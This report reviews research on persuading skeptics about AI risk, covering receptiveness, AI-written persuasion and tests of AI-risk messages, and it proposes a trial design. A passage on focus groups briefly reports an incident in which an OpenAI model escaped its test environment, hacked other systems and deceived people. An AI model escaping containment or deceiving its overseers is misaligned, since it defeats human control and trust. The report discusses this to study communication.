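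People who teach receptiveness don't always aim to change minds. Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023) trained supporters of vaccination to signal receptiveness in five pre-registered experiments. They questioned whether persuasion was a realistic goal on such a divisive subject, and aimed instead to make the disagreement less damaging and future conversations more likely. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* adds that the style can spread from one side to the other. It recommends changing what people say, which others can observe and measure, before trying to change what they feel. Keeping the conversation open may be a sensible goal for AI risk, because a skeptic who is willing to talk again in six months will have new evidence to consider by then.

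The effect of an admission also depends on who makes it. In a 2021 review, the marketing researchers Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala considered four ways in which speakers seem to weaken their own case: expressing uncertainty, acknowledging mistakes, pointing out drawbacks and asking questions. These often made speakers more persuasive by engaging listeners and improving their opinion of the speaker, but they appeared to work better for experts and people of high status. Listeners may hear confidence and honesty when a well-known AI researcher says "I could be wrong about this", but may think that a volunteer at a street stall who says the same thing doesn't know the subject.

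A speaker can also lose support by being open-minded. Opinion Science's *Showing Open-Mindedness with Mohamed Hussein*, a podcast episode, discusses a 2024 paper by Hussein and Christian Wheeler on the drawbacks of being receptive across party lines. When a campaigner grants a skeptic's point in public, some fellow campaigners may see the concession as weakness. The speaker may lose less support on AI risk wherever opinion does not follow party lines, and less still if the concession is made in private.

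Research on trust in scientists offers some indirect support for candor. In 2024 Jonah Koetke and colleagues reported five pre-registered studies, with 2,034 participants in all, on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be mistaken. In three of the studies, participants read about a scientist described as either high or low in humility. They trusted the humble scientist more and were more inclined to believe the research. Part of that difference may come from dislike of the arrogant scientist, since the humble one was not compared with an ordinary scientist. Reading that somebody is humble is also different from hearing that person admit a specific error or gap. A speaker on AI risk who says "I don't know how fast this will go" shows this kind of humility by admitting a limit to their own knowledge. The studies provide little evidence about the effect of admitting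 a limit of AI, such as "AI still misreads pictures".

### What AI-written persuasion shows about facts

Large language models have made much larger persuasion experiments practical. In 2025 Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reported three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies.

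Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which relies on listening without judgment and exchanging personal experiences, did worse than that instruction. So did moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

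This result is a reason not to rely on manner alone, but it doesn't show that receptiveness fails between people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that listeners may find an AI less empathic than a human, which would put the gentler strategies at a disadvantage. The figure of 0.3 points also doesn't mean that every extra fact will help, because the researchers randomized the strategies, not the number of claims. People at dinner may also be quicker to stop listening to someone reciting 25 facts than participants in a paid survey would be.

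In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 could shift Americans' views on immigration and schools by about 2.5 to 4 points. Their two experiments, with roughly 1,800 people each, compared a single generic message with a message tailored to the reader, a six-turn argument, and a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. None of the more elaborate methods clearly beat the generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring added little, less than half a point, but they found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a static message. Small samples alone don't explain the disagreement, because Argyle and colleagues could have detected a difference of 2 points, and the gap between conversation and static messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' British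 experiments was about 3. The two studies also used different models, issues and countries.

Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78 to 62 percent. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. In one test, a model told to make facts up persuaded no better than a model given the ordinary information instructions. The test was mild because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but its result doesn't support the idea that convenient falsehoods persuade better than true statements.

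### An admission has to be true on the day

The same standard applies to admissions of AI's limits, although a false one is easy to excuse because it seems modest. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned against describing AI as less capable than it is. He argued that researchers, reacting against hype, were citing the failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. For example, in 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. Other researchers kept citing this result after much stronger systems had replaced those 16. Bowman worried that such claims would damage researchers' credibility when they warned of present harms, and would leave society less prepared for more powerful AI.

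If a speaker on AI risk admits a limitation that AI doesn't have, the admission confirms a mistaken reason for being calm, and listeners who know better will stop trusting the rest of the message. The speaker needs to choose a limitation that still exists and cite a source recent enough to show it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. The team, from Google, wrote 136 short questions that most people find easy and three variations on each, for a total of 544. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 AI models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. A stricter standard required a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each. The same five models met it for 86 percent of the questions on average, and the best of them, GPT-6.2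 Astra, met it for 92 percent.

Across all 18 models, visual perception errors caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Letting a model reason for longer did little to fix these errors. A high reasoning setting raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

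The wording of the admission matters, because "AI cannot count objects in a picture" would be false. The top models answered every question correctly at least once in 16 attempts. When one of the stronger models made a mistake, it was usually on only one of the four versions. Kelly and colleagues therefore found that the models lacked reliability more than ability. They also chose questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong, so the exam doesn't measure how often AI errs in ordinary use.

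A speaker also shouldn't say that AI fails where any person would succeed. Four people tried each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Of their answers to the questions that stayed in the exam, 91 percent were right, even though the researchers had removed any question that fewer than three of the four could solve. The models almost always solved the logical deduction questions, on which people did worst, but did badly on counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

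With these findings, a speaker can replace an admission that has gone out of date:

> AI is still terrible at math, so I can see why it doesn't scare you. But it's improving fast.

The first sentence was fair in 2021. By December 2026 it was absurd, because a mathematician at Anthropic had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis the month before, as Williams noted. A current version might be:

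> You're right that these systems still make mistakes on easy tasks. Google researchers tested them in November on simple questions, like how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The best five got at least 96 percent right on one try. But when they had to get four versions right, four times each, they succeeded only 86 percent of the time. Most of the mistakes, across all the systems tested, came from misreading pictures. Breaking into a computer mostly involves text and code, though, and an attacker who fails can try again.

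The new version is longer, but it contains several facts that the listener can check, and its last sentence answers the objection that the admission invites. That answer is incomplete because the models answered single exam questions without tools, which can't show whether a model would stay reliable through a week of work. A skeptic could reasonably ask about that, and the speaker would need other evidence, such as METR's measurements of long software tasks.

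This version will also become outdated. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 met the strict standard on 50 percent of the questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 74 percent. Anyone who prints the admission in a leaflet should date it and check it again before reprinting.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

The experiments covered subjects such as dental care, condom use, consumer products, vaccines and immigration. Answering an objection once it is raised and giving evidence probably help in arguments about AI too, because the reasons they work have little to do with the subject. Skeptics may even be easier to persuade than their reputation suggests. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people who initially disagreed by 26 points, compared with 16 for participants as a whole. But a month after conversations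 with GPT-4o, only about two-fifths of the immediate effect remained, and a political opinion differs from a forecast about a technology. Where they exist, tests of messages about AI risk are a better guide.

Admissions about AI also differ from those in most of these subjects, where the objection and the claim concern the same thing. A vaccine, for example, has side effects, but its benefits are larger. A speaker on AI risk admits a limitation of today's systems and makes a claim about later ones. A listener who agrees with the admission still needs a reason to think the limitation will disappear or won't matter. With a listener like Narayanan, who expects capable AI to spread slowly, the speaker concedes a point that neither of them disputed.

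## What have tests of AI-risk messages found?

Most tests of messages about AI itself have found that reading headlines, an essay or a short argument about AI risk leaves people slightly more worried. Much less is known about how capability skeptics respond, because researchers have rarely studied them separately. No published randomized trial appears to have compared conditional wording with a flat forecast among skeptics. Some results still help in choosing between the two, particularly those on counterarguments and on what makes a future danger believable.

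### How far one message moves people

The largest tests are three pre-registered experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare conditional with unconditional headlines or report results for skeptics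 separately.

A much older experiment suggests that a small effect can last. In September 2016, about three thousand readers of Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex took part in his *AI Persuasion Experiment*. The last digit of each reader's birth date determined whether they read one of four essays on AI risk or a placebo essay about whether the universe is a simulation. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of each AI-risk essay ended up more concerned than readers of the placebo, and the four essays did not differ significantly in their effect. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

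Those readers were unusual, since 60 percent already knew the subject fairly well and only about 2 percent had never heard of it. By one commenter's count, 3,627 people answered the first survey and 2,347 the follow-up, so more than a third dropped out. Another commenter suspected that people had answered politely because they liked Alexander. He had removed the essays' bylines, but everyone knew he was running the survey.

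*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the American public by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. The question began "If humanity develops very advanced AI technology", so a capability skeptic could answer it without predicting that this would happen.

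In the main round, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifteen. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and the result is too weak to show that the arguments worked.

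People report much larger changes when a researcher asks them whether a text affected them. Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79 percent said it had made them more concerned. Wilson had no control group and did not measure concern beforehand. He calls the effect on concern moderate, but the statistic he cites measures how much the four texts differed in their effect, not how much they changed people's concern. Those differences were not statistically significant.

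### A talk to people who were already worried

The largest measured shift comes from an audience with few obvious doubters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book event on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected in advance, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after the event that could be matched.

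The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if its developers proceeded "largely unimpeded". The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. That sounds like a jump of 20 points, but the width of the ranges exaggerates it. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down, and 54 chose the same range both times. The shift depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

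| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, as one might expect of people hearing the arguments for the first time. The fall among experts amounts to two people. Alexander's results offer little support for this pattern. His less familiar readers moved by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 overall, and he did not consider the gap meaningful.

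Self-selection is a serious problem here. The Harvard audience started at 50 percent, while AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5 percent to nearly the same question, without the assumption about unimpeded development. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, and one of the two researchers was evaluating his own talk. People who have just heard an hour of argument may also feel some pressure to agree with it. The audience survey had no question about how capable people expected AI to become, so it cannot identify capability skeptics. A talk to a room of doubters would probably persuade fewer than 60 percent of the newcomers.

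### Counterarguments and the form of the question

The most useful result for concessive framing comes from AI Impacts, which at first mistakenly listed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. If the 28 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in eighty. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall.

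This fits Allen and colleagues' finding that merely mentioning objections weakens a message. The evidence from AI Impacts is still thin, because it changed the page between rounds and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so a difference between the groups could explain some of the reversal. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply. At Harvard, Soares had the chance to reply to Kestin's objections, and estimates rose, but nobody there heard a one-sided version for comparison.

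The answer format also affected the results. AI Impacts let people answer with a slider, a text box or buttons marked with ranges. Slider users changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Button users gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything, probably because two of the buttons, "<1%" and "1–5%", made small numbers look normal. Across all formats, the average starting estimate was 24 percent and the median was 11 percent. The difference between a skeptic's estimate in one survey and a believer's in another may therefore partly reflect the answer format.

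AI Impacts also tested a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It introduced this argument, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their risk estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness, then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

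### Executives, an incident and science fiction

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing which evidence makes a future catastrophe seem possible to someone who doubts it. It ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of these groups, in late July and mid-August. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to record their reaction from moment to moment.

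The July script moved from present worries, such as jobs and harm to children, to catastrophic risks, which it supported with warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more details emerged of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious then replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers they had considered speculative now seemed real to them.

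Unlike a self-driving crash, this incident showed skill as well as bad conduct. It was also much smaller than the catastrophe in the script, so the speaker still has to argue from the incident to the catastrophe.

Besides including the incident, the August script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", a mild concession. It also dropped the distrusted executives and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The improvement could have come from the incident, the acknowledgment, the missing executives or some combination. Engagious credits the incident, which is a reasonable guess given how participants reacted to it. Separating the causes would take at least four scripts, one for each combination of including or omitting the incident and the acknowledgment, with listeners randomly assigned to them. Engagious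 also gives no sample sizes or dial scores, so readers cannot tell how large its "sizable persuasive effect" was.

The acknowledgment may also have had a drawback. Participants in August brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several other films and shows, and Engagious suspects that its own script prompted them. People seem to rarely raise the science fiction objection unprompted. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that only 2.9 percent of people who rejected a warning about extinction called it science fiction. A speaker who opens with "I know this sounds like a movie" may be answering an objection the listener didn't have.

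Warnings from authorities also did poorly in the AI Impacts poll, where the argument from expert opinion was the worst of the eleven at raising estimates. The argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5 percent, while the average participant started at 24 percent. A reader suggested that the expert figure pulled people's estimates down toward it. If so, it might raise the estimate of a skeptic who starts below 1 percent. AI Impacts did not report the results by starting estimate, so this remains a guess.

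### Why people reject the extinction warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why. It then sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason:

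| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement has little to do with AI's capabilities, and the statement's wording made that objection likely. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and some of them might have accepted a warning without one.

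The "not yet" group, about 74 people, is the natural audience for the message "You're right that AI can't do this today". One person complained that Siri could not reliably take down a text message. But several already accepted the conditional, writing that AI might become dangerous in a few years or in the far future, and concluded that nobody needs to worry now. Rethink Priorities was struck by how often people treated that conclusion as obvious.

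Repeating "if it keeps improving" adds nothing for a listener who thinks dangerous AI is far off. The argument also needs to address how long preparation takes. If dangerous systems are fifteen years away and reliable safeguards take ten years to develop, work has to begin within five. A listener can accept this and still think the danger is far off. Rethink Priorities similarly recommends arguing that preparations must start well in advance.

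Most of the roughly 17 people in the "not capable" group said that AI has no consciousness, emotions or will of its own. Admitting that AI still miscounts mugs in a picture would not address that belief. The speaker would do better to explain why a system without feelings could still pursue a harmful goal.

These proportions come from paid online participants who did not represent the whole population, and people do not always know why they hold a view. The data are also three years old. The complaint about Siri would be harder to make today, and some of the "not yet" group may no longer think it is too early.

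### Leading with jobs and children

Some campaigners would avoid the dispute about future capability and talk about harms that people already see. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a Seismic Foundation paper. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set as reasons to take actions such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

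This method ranks 18 messages against one another, so one must come last even if all of them would move people. A low rank for extinction therefore does not show that the message fails. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk raised the perceived danger without consistently reducing concern about immediate harms. Both results can be true if people believe such a warning but are more inclined to sign a petition about their children. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd text can distort its average. For example, a single message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

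Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about present harms will produce rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that a campaign might lead to age limits on chatbots instead. Concern about present harms also does not necessarily persuade people that catastrophe is a risk. Engagious's researchers had expected present worries to make the later dangers more credible, but in July they found that much of the audience still considered the case for catastrophic risk implausible.

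Policy requests did better than predictions in those groups. In July, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures more than "more regulation" in general. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarizes an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants. In that study, fear and a credible message did most to raise perceived risk, but support for regulation seemed to depend even more on conveying that regulation could work. A speaker who wants a skeptic's support for a rule may gain more from explaining the rule than from saying more about the danger.

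### The comparison nobody has made

One experiment varied when AI was supposed to arrive, which is close to varying the "if" in a conditional argument. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarizes the work, by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. None of the forecasts much changed support for measures such as retraining.

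If that explanation is right, a speaker who insists on a date the listener finds absurd may lose the argument immediately, and saying "if" might avoid the problem. But the experiment does not establish this. One forecast can have a significant effect and another fall just short even when the two don't reliably differ. People told that the breakthrough was imminent were not significantly more or less alarmed than those given distant dates. All the dated versions were also forecasts rather than conditionals, and the danger they described was unemployment.

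Readers of Alexander's essays seem to have changed their minds slightly more about how dangerous advanced AI would be than about whether it is coming. On a ten-point scale, their rating of the likelihood of human-level AI before 2100 rose by 0.2, from 5.7 to 5.9. Their rating of the likelihood that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose by 0.4, and that a hostile one would defeat humanity by 0.3. The gap is tiny, though, and Alexander thought that general alarm might have raised several answers together.

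A trial that settled the matter would start with people who doubt the antecedent. Several weeks beforehand, researchers could ask a large sample how likely AI is to outdo any human team at research, planning and hacking by 2035, and invite those who answered below 20 percent. Someone like Narayanan, whose doubt concerns the speed of AI's effects, might not qualify. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant to one of four messages or a control:

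| | No admission | Admission with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | "By 2035, AI will outdo any human team at research, planning and hacking." | "AI still misreads simple pictures, but hacking mostly involves text and code. By 2035, AI will outdo any human team at research, planning and hacking." |
| **Conditional** | "Suppose that by 2035, AI outdoes any human team at research, planning and hacking." | "AI still misreads simple pictures, but hacking mostly involves text and code. Suppose that by 2035, AI outdoes any human team at research, planning and hacking." |

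The rest of each message would be identical, with evidence of progress, an account of the danger and a request for a safety rule. Versions without an admission would include a neutral sentence to keep the length equal. The control group would read about AI in music. This group is essential because people selected for unusually low estimates will tend to give somewhat higher ones the next time, whatever they read in between.

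All participants would enter two probabilities from 0 to 100, one that AI reaches the stated level by 2035 and one that a catastrophe follows if it does. Asking only about overall concern would hide the difference between the messages. For example, if a participant starts at 10 percent for each, the total risk is 1 percent, and it rises to 2 percent whether a flat message doubles the first probability or a conditional message doubles the second. Participants would also rate their support for the rule, rate how honest and how evasive the writer seemed, and choose whether to read a longer article. The researchers would name support for the rule as the main outcome in advance, because it is what the speaker is asking for.

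The trial would need to be large. If support is measured from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 1,090 people on each side of the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between flat and conditional wording. By O'Keefe's figures, the average gain from answering objections would be about 4 points on that scale. If a third of participants drop out before the follow-up, as in Alexander's experiment, the trial would have to start with about 820 people in each of the five groups, or 4,100 in total. If one adult in four qualified as a skeptic, researchers would have to screen about 16,400. That is expensive but ordinary for recent persuasion research, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several times as many. Testing whether an admission helps more in one wording than in the other would take an even larger sample.

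The first follow-up, a month later, would show how much of any effect had lasted. The second, after six months, would give every participant the same up-to-date account of what AI can do and then repeat the questions. Conditional framing may have a delayed effect that an immediate test would miss. A skeptic might put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if very capable AI is built, but the chance of such AI at 10 percent, which makes their estimate of the total risk only 2 percent. If new evidence then raises the chance of such AI to 50 percent, their estimate of the total risk rises to 10 percent without anyone having to argue about the danger again.

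## When do these arguments sound evasive or like hype?

Some skeptics take "if capabilities keep improving" as a prediction that can never turn out wrong, or as free publicity for AI companies. People who are more worried than the speaker think the wording is timid, and suspect that the speaker expects something far worse and won't say so. Both groups object largely because the speaker doesn't say how likely they think the condition is or what anyone should do about it.

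### A claim that can't lose

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025), an artist who explores the glitches and limits of AI systems, compares a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a church service for someone else's faith. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Salvaggio finds the evidence for it flimsy and complains that AGI is always at the end of "an arbitrary six-to-ten-year timeline".

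Conditional arguments about AI risk sound evasive when the predicted date keeps moving or is never given. If someone says "within ten years" in 2025 and again in 2030, the deadline moves before anyone can check it, and without a date there is no deadline to check. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but parts of the conditional can still be tested. Engineers who say that a bridge will fall in a magnitude 8 earthquake can test its beams without waiting for the earthquake. Researchers can likewise use existing AI systems to test whether a system pursuing a goal will get around its developers' restrictions. A skeptic who asks what could count against the claim deserves an answer about the testable parts as well as a date for the whole.

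The charge of retreat is more serious because it concerns honesty. A speaker tells a sympathetic audience that AI will soon be able to kill everyone, then tells a skeptic that the point was only to be prepared in case it could. Once the skeptic has gone, the speaker returns to the first claim. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this maneuver after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose owners lived in a pleasant courtyard and ran to the tower when attacked. Salvaggio describes a milder case, in which presenters report that AI is disrupting the market less than expected, then take questions as if it were causing immense economic upheaval. A volunteer who used both of the Center for AI Safety's guides could switch between claims in this way without noticing.

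A speaker can reasonably give up a strong claim after hearing a good objection, as long as they also ask for less. The mere possibility that AI will become dangerous can justify funding research. A worldwide halt to AI development would cost far more, so a speaker who wants one has to argue that the danger is likely enough to justify it. A listener who suspects a retreat to a weaker claim can ask which claim the request depends on.

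The linguist Emily Bender, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrot", objects to excusing a product's present faults by pointing to later versions. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a 2025 podcast interview, Bender calls these excuses "citations to the future" and says nobody forgives a new car for getting 35 miles to the gallon because a later one will get 50. Bender was describing people who promote AI, but concessive warnings follow the same pattern ("it makes mistakes now, but just wait"). Bender's rule is a good one for a car buyer, but a regulator setting fuel standards for cars that will go on sale in five years has to forecast, and should start from how mileage has changed so far. A forecast about AI can similarly start from METR's record of the increasingly long software tasks that AI can complete.

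### When a warning works as an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the promoters' picture of a technology and turns it into a warning. The introduction to VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, is harsher, describing the claim that a technology could ruin us all as "what people tell you when they're selling something". According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, which summarizes a 2024 essay, Vinsel also faults critical scholars for preferring to study the latest emerging technologies, which few people use yet, over the things that are hurting people now. Chatbots are now too widely used to fit that description, but superintelligence still fits it.

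Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the same accusation against believers in AI risk. Bender told KQED that saying a system is so powerful it will kill us all is a way of saying that it's very powerful. On this view, optimists and "doomers" agree that AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how it will turn out. Hanna added that they are often the same people, citing the lead author of "AI 2027" as an OpenAI employee. But that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company in 2024, the year before the scenario appeared. The description better fits the heads of AI companies, who warn of catastrophe while raising money to build the technology they warn about.

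A claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it. A drug company that lists a lethal side effect may make the drug sound strong, but patients still need to know about it. What the speaker asks for is a better guide to whether a warning serves the company. Saying "our product could end the world" promotes the product if the speaker asks for nothing, or asks only that the right company build it first. But it would cost the company money if the speaker asked for outside inspectors to be able to block the product's release and got it.

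Salvaggio calls people who worry about AI well-meaning and doesn't accuse them of fraud, but objects to the effect of their language. People who hear that today's chatbots are six to ten years from superhuman intellect may decide that chatbots are already reliable enough for jobs they will do badly. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving people a warning and then asking which decisions they would hand over to an AI. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but someone can believe AI has that capability and still refuse to let a chatbot diagnose them.

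The essay's description of the technology is outdated. In October 2025 Salvaggio called the machine "hopelessly stupid" and attributed much of its apparent improvement to design tricks that make it seem more reliable. Williams cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Claude in November 2026, which design tricks can't explain.

Calling AI a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, to avoid the charge of hype would not satisfy the writer Audrey Watters. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk from November 23, Watters (2026) says that doomers vastly exaggerate what AI can do, but also rejects "normal" because it suggests that technology always moves in one direction, toward progress. Drawing on David Noble's history of industrial automation, Watters argues that corporate and military interests shape the technology. Watters says people have a choice, even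 though they are told they must surrender to the inevitable, "whether it's doom or abundance".

The record contradicts Watters on capability, but the point about choice exposes a weakness in the standard wording. The phrase "if capabilities keep improving" makes the improvement sound automatic, while "if companies keep building more capable systems" identifies who could stop it. A conditional can include that choice more easily than a flat forecast such as "AI will outdo us by 2030", which presents the outcome as settled.

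### Saying less than you believe

Speakers who make concessions can lose the respect of their allies. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, explains why some allies object. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to say what they actually believe, "loudly and often". He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

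Soares's main argument is that a small request doesn't fit an enormous danger. The California legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. In Soares's summary, it more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. He argues that people who really thought everyone was going to die would ask for more than paperwork, so politicians saw the bill as an attempt to burden an ordinary industry with regulations that favored its biggest firms. He understates the bill, which also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Still, listeners can reasonably draw this inference, because they have to judge what a speaker believes by what the speaker asks for. A speaker may make a small request only because they expect a larger one to fail. In that case, they can say so: "I'd rather nobody built this. This bill is what could pass this year."

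The evidence for bluntness is anecdotal. Soares says he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and few celebrities replied to cold emails. The endorsements show that some readers thought a blunt book was worth recommending, but not that it changed skeptics' minds or that a more hedged book would have done worse. Soares also says that he and a friend who helped write SB 1047 each saw its failure as support for their own view. The endorsements later surprised the friend, who pointed out that courage might not have worked in 2023 even if it worked in 2025.

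Soares uses "courage" to refer to the content of a message. He accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash, so a speaker could follow his advice and still use the receptive wording that Yeomans and colleagues recommend. What his advice requires also depends on how likely the speaker thinks superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it is 80 percent likely within ten years, but says only "if", misleads a listener who takes the word as a sign of real doubt, while someone who puts it at 10 percent would mislead by leaving the "if" out.

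Overstating a danger can also do harm later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a 2022 randomized trial, compared certain and uncertain announcements about a COVID-19 vaccine. It concluded that sounding certain can help at first but does damage in the long run if the certainty is unwarranted, particularly where people are likely to meet conflicting information. Anyone who warns about AI should expect listeners to meet such information, since a skeptic can take just minutes to find a well-known expert who disagrees.

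### What listeners hear in "can", "possible" and "if"

Watters quotes Joseph Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The warning gives a date but no probability, since "could" fits a 1 percent chance as well as a 60 percent one.

Speakers and listeners tend to associate "can" with different probabilities. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences about the batteries. Participants wrote that the batteries "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5. Speakers thus use "can" for the most extreme outcome, which is usually improbable. Yet in a further experiment, people took statements with "can" to describe probable outcomes. A speaker who says that AI can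 escape human control, meaning that this is a remote possibility, may therefore lead a listener to expect it. If the listener later learns that the speaker meant a 2 percent chance, they have some reason to feel misled.

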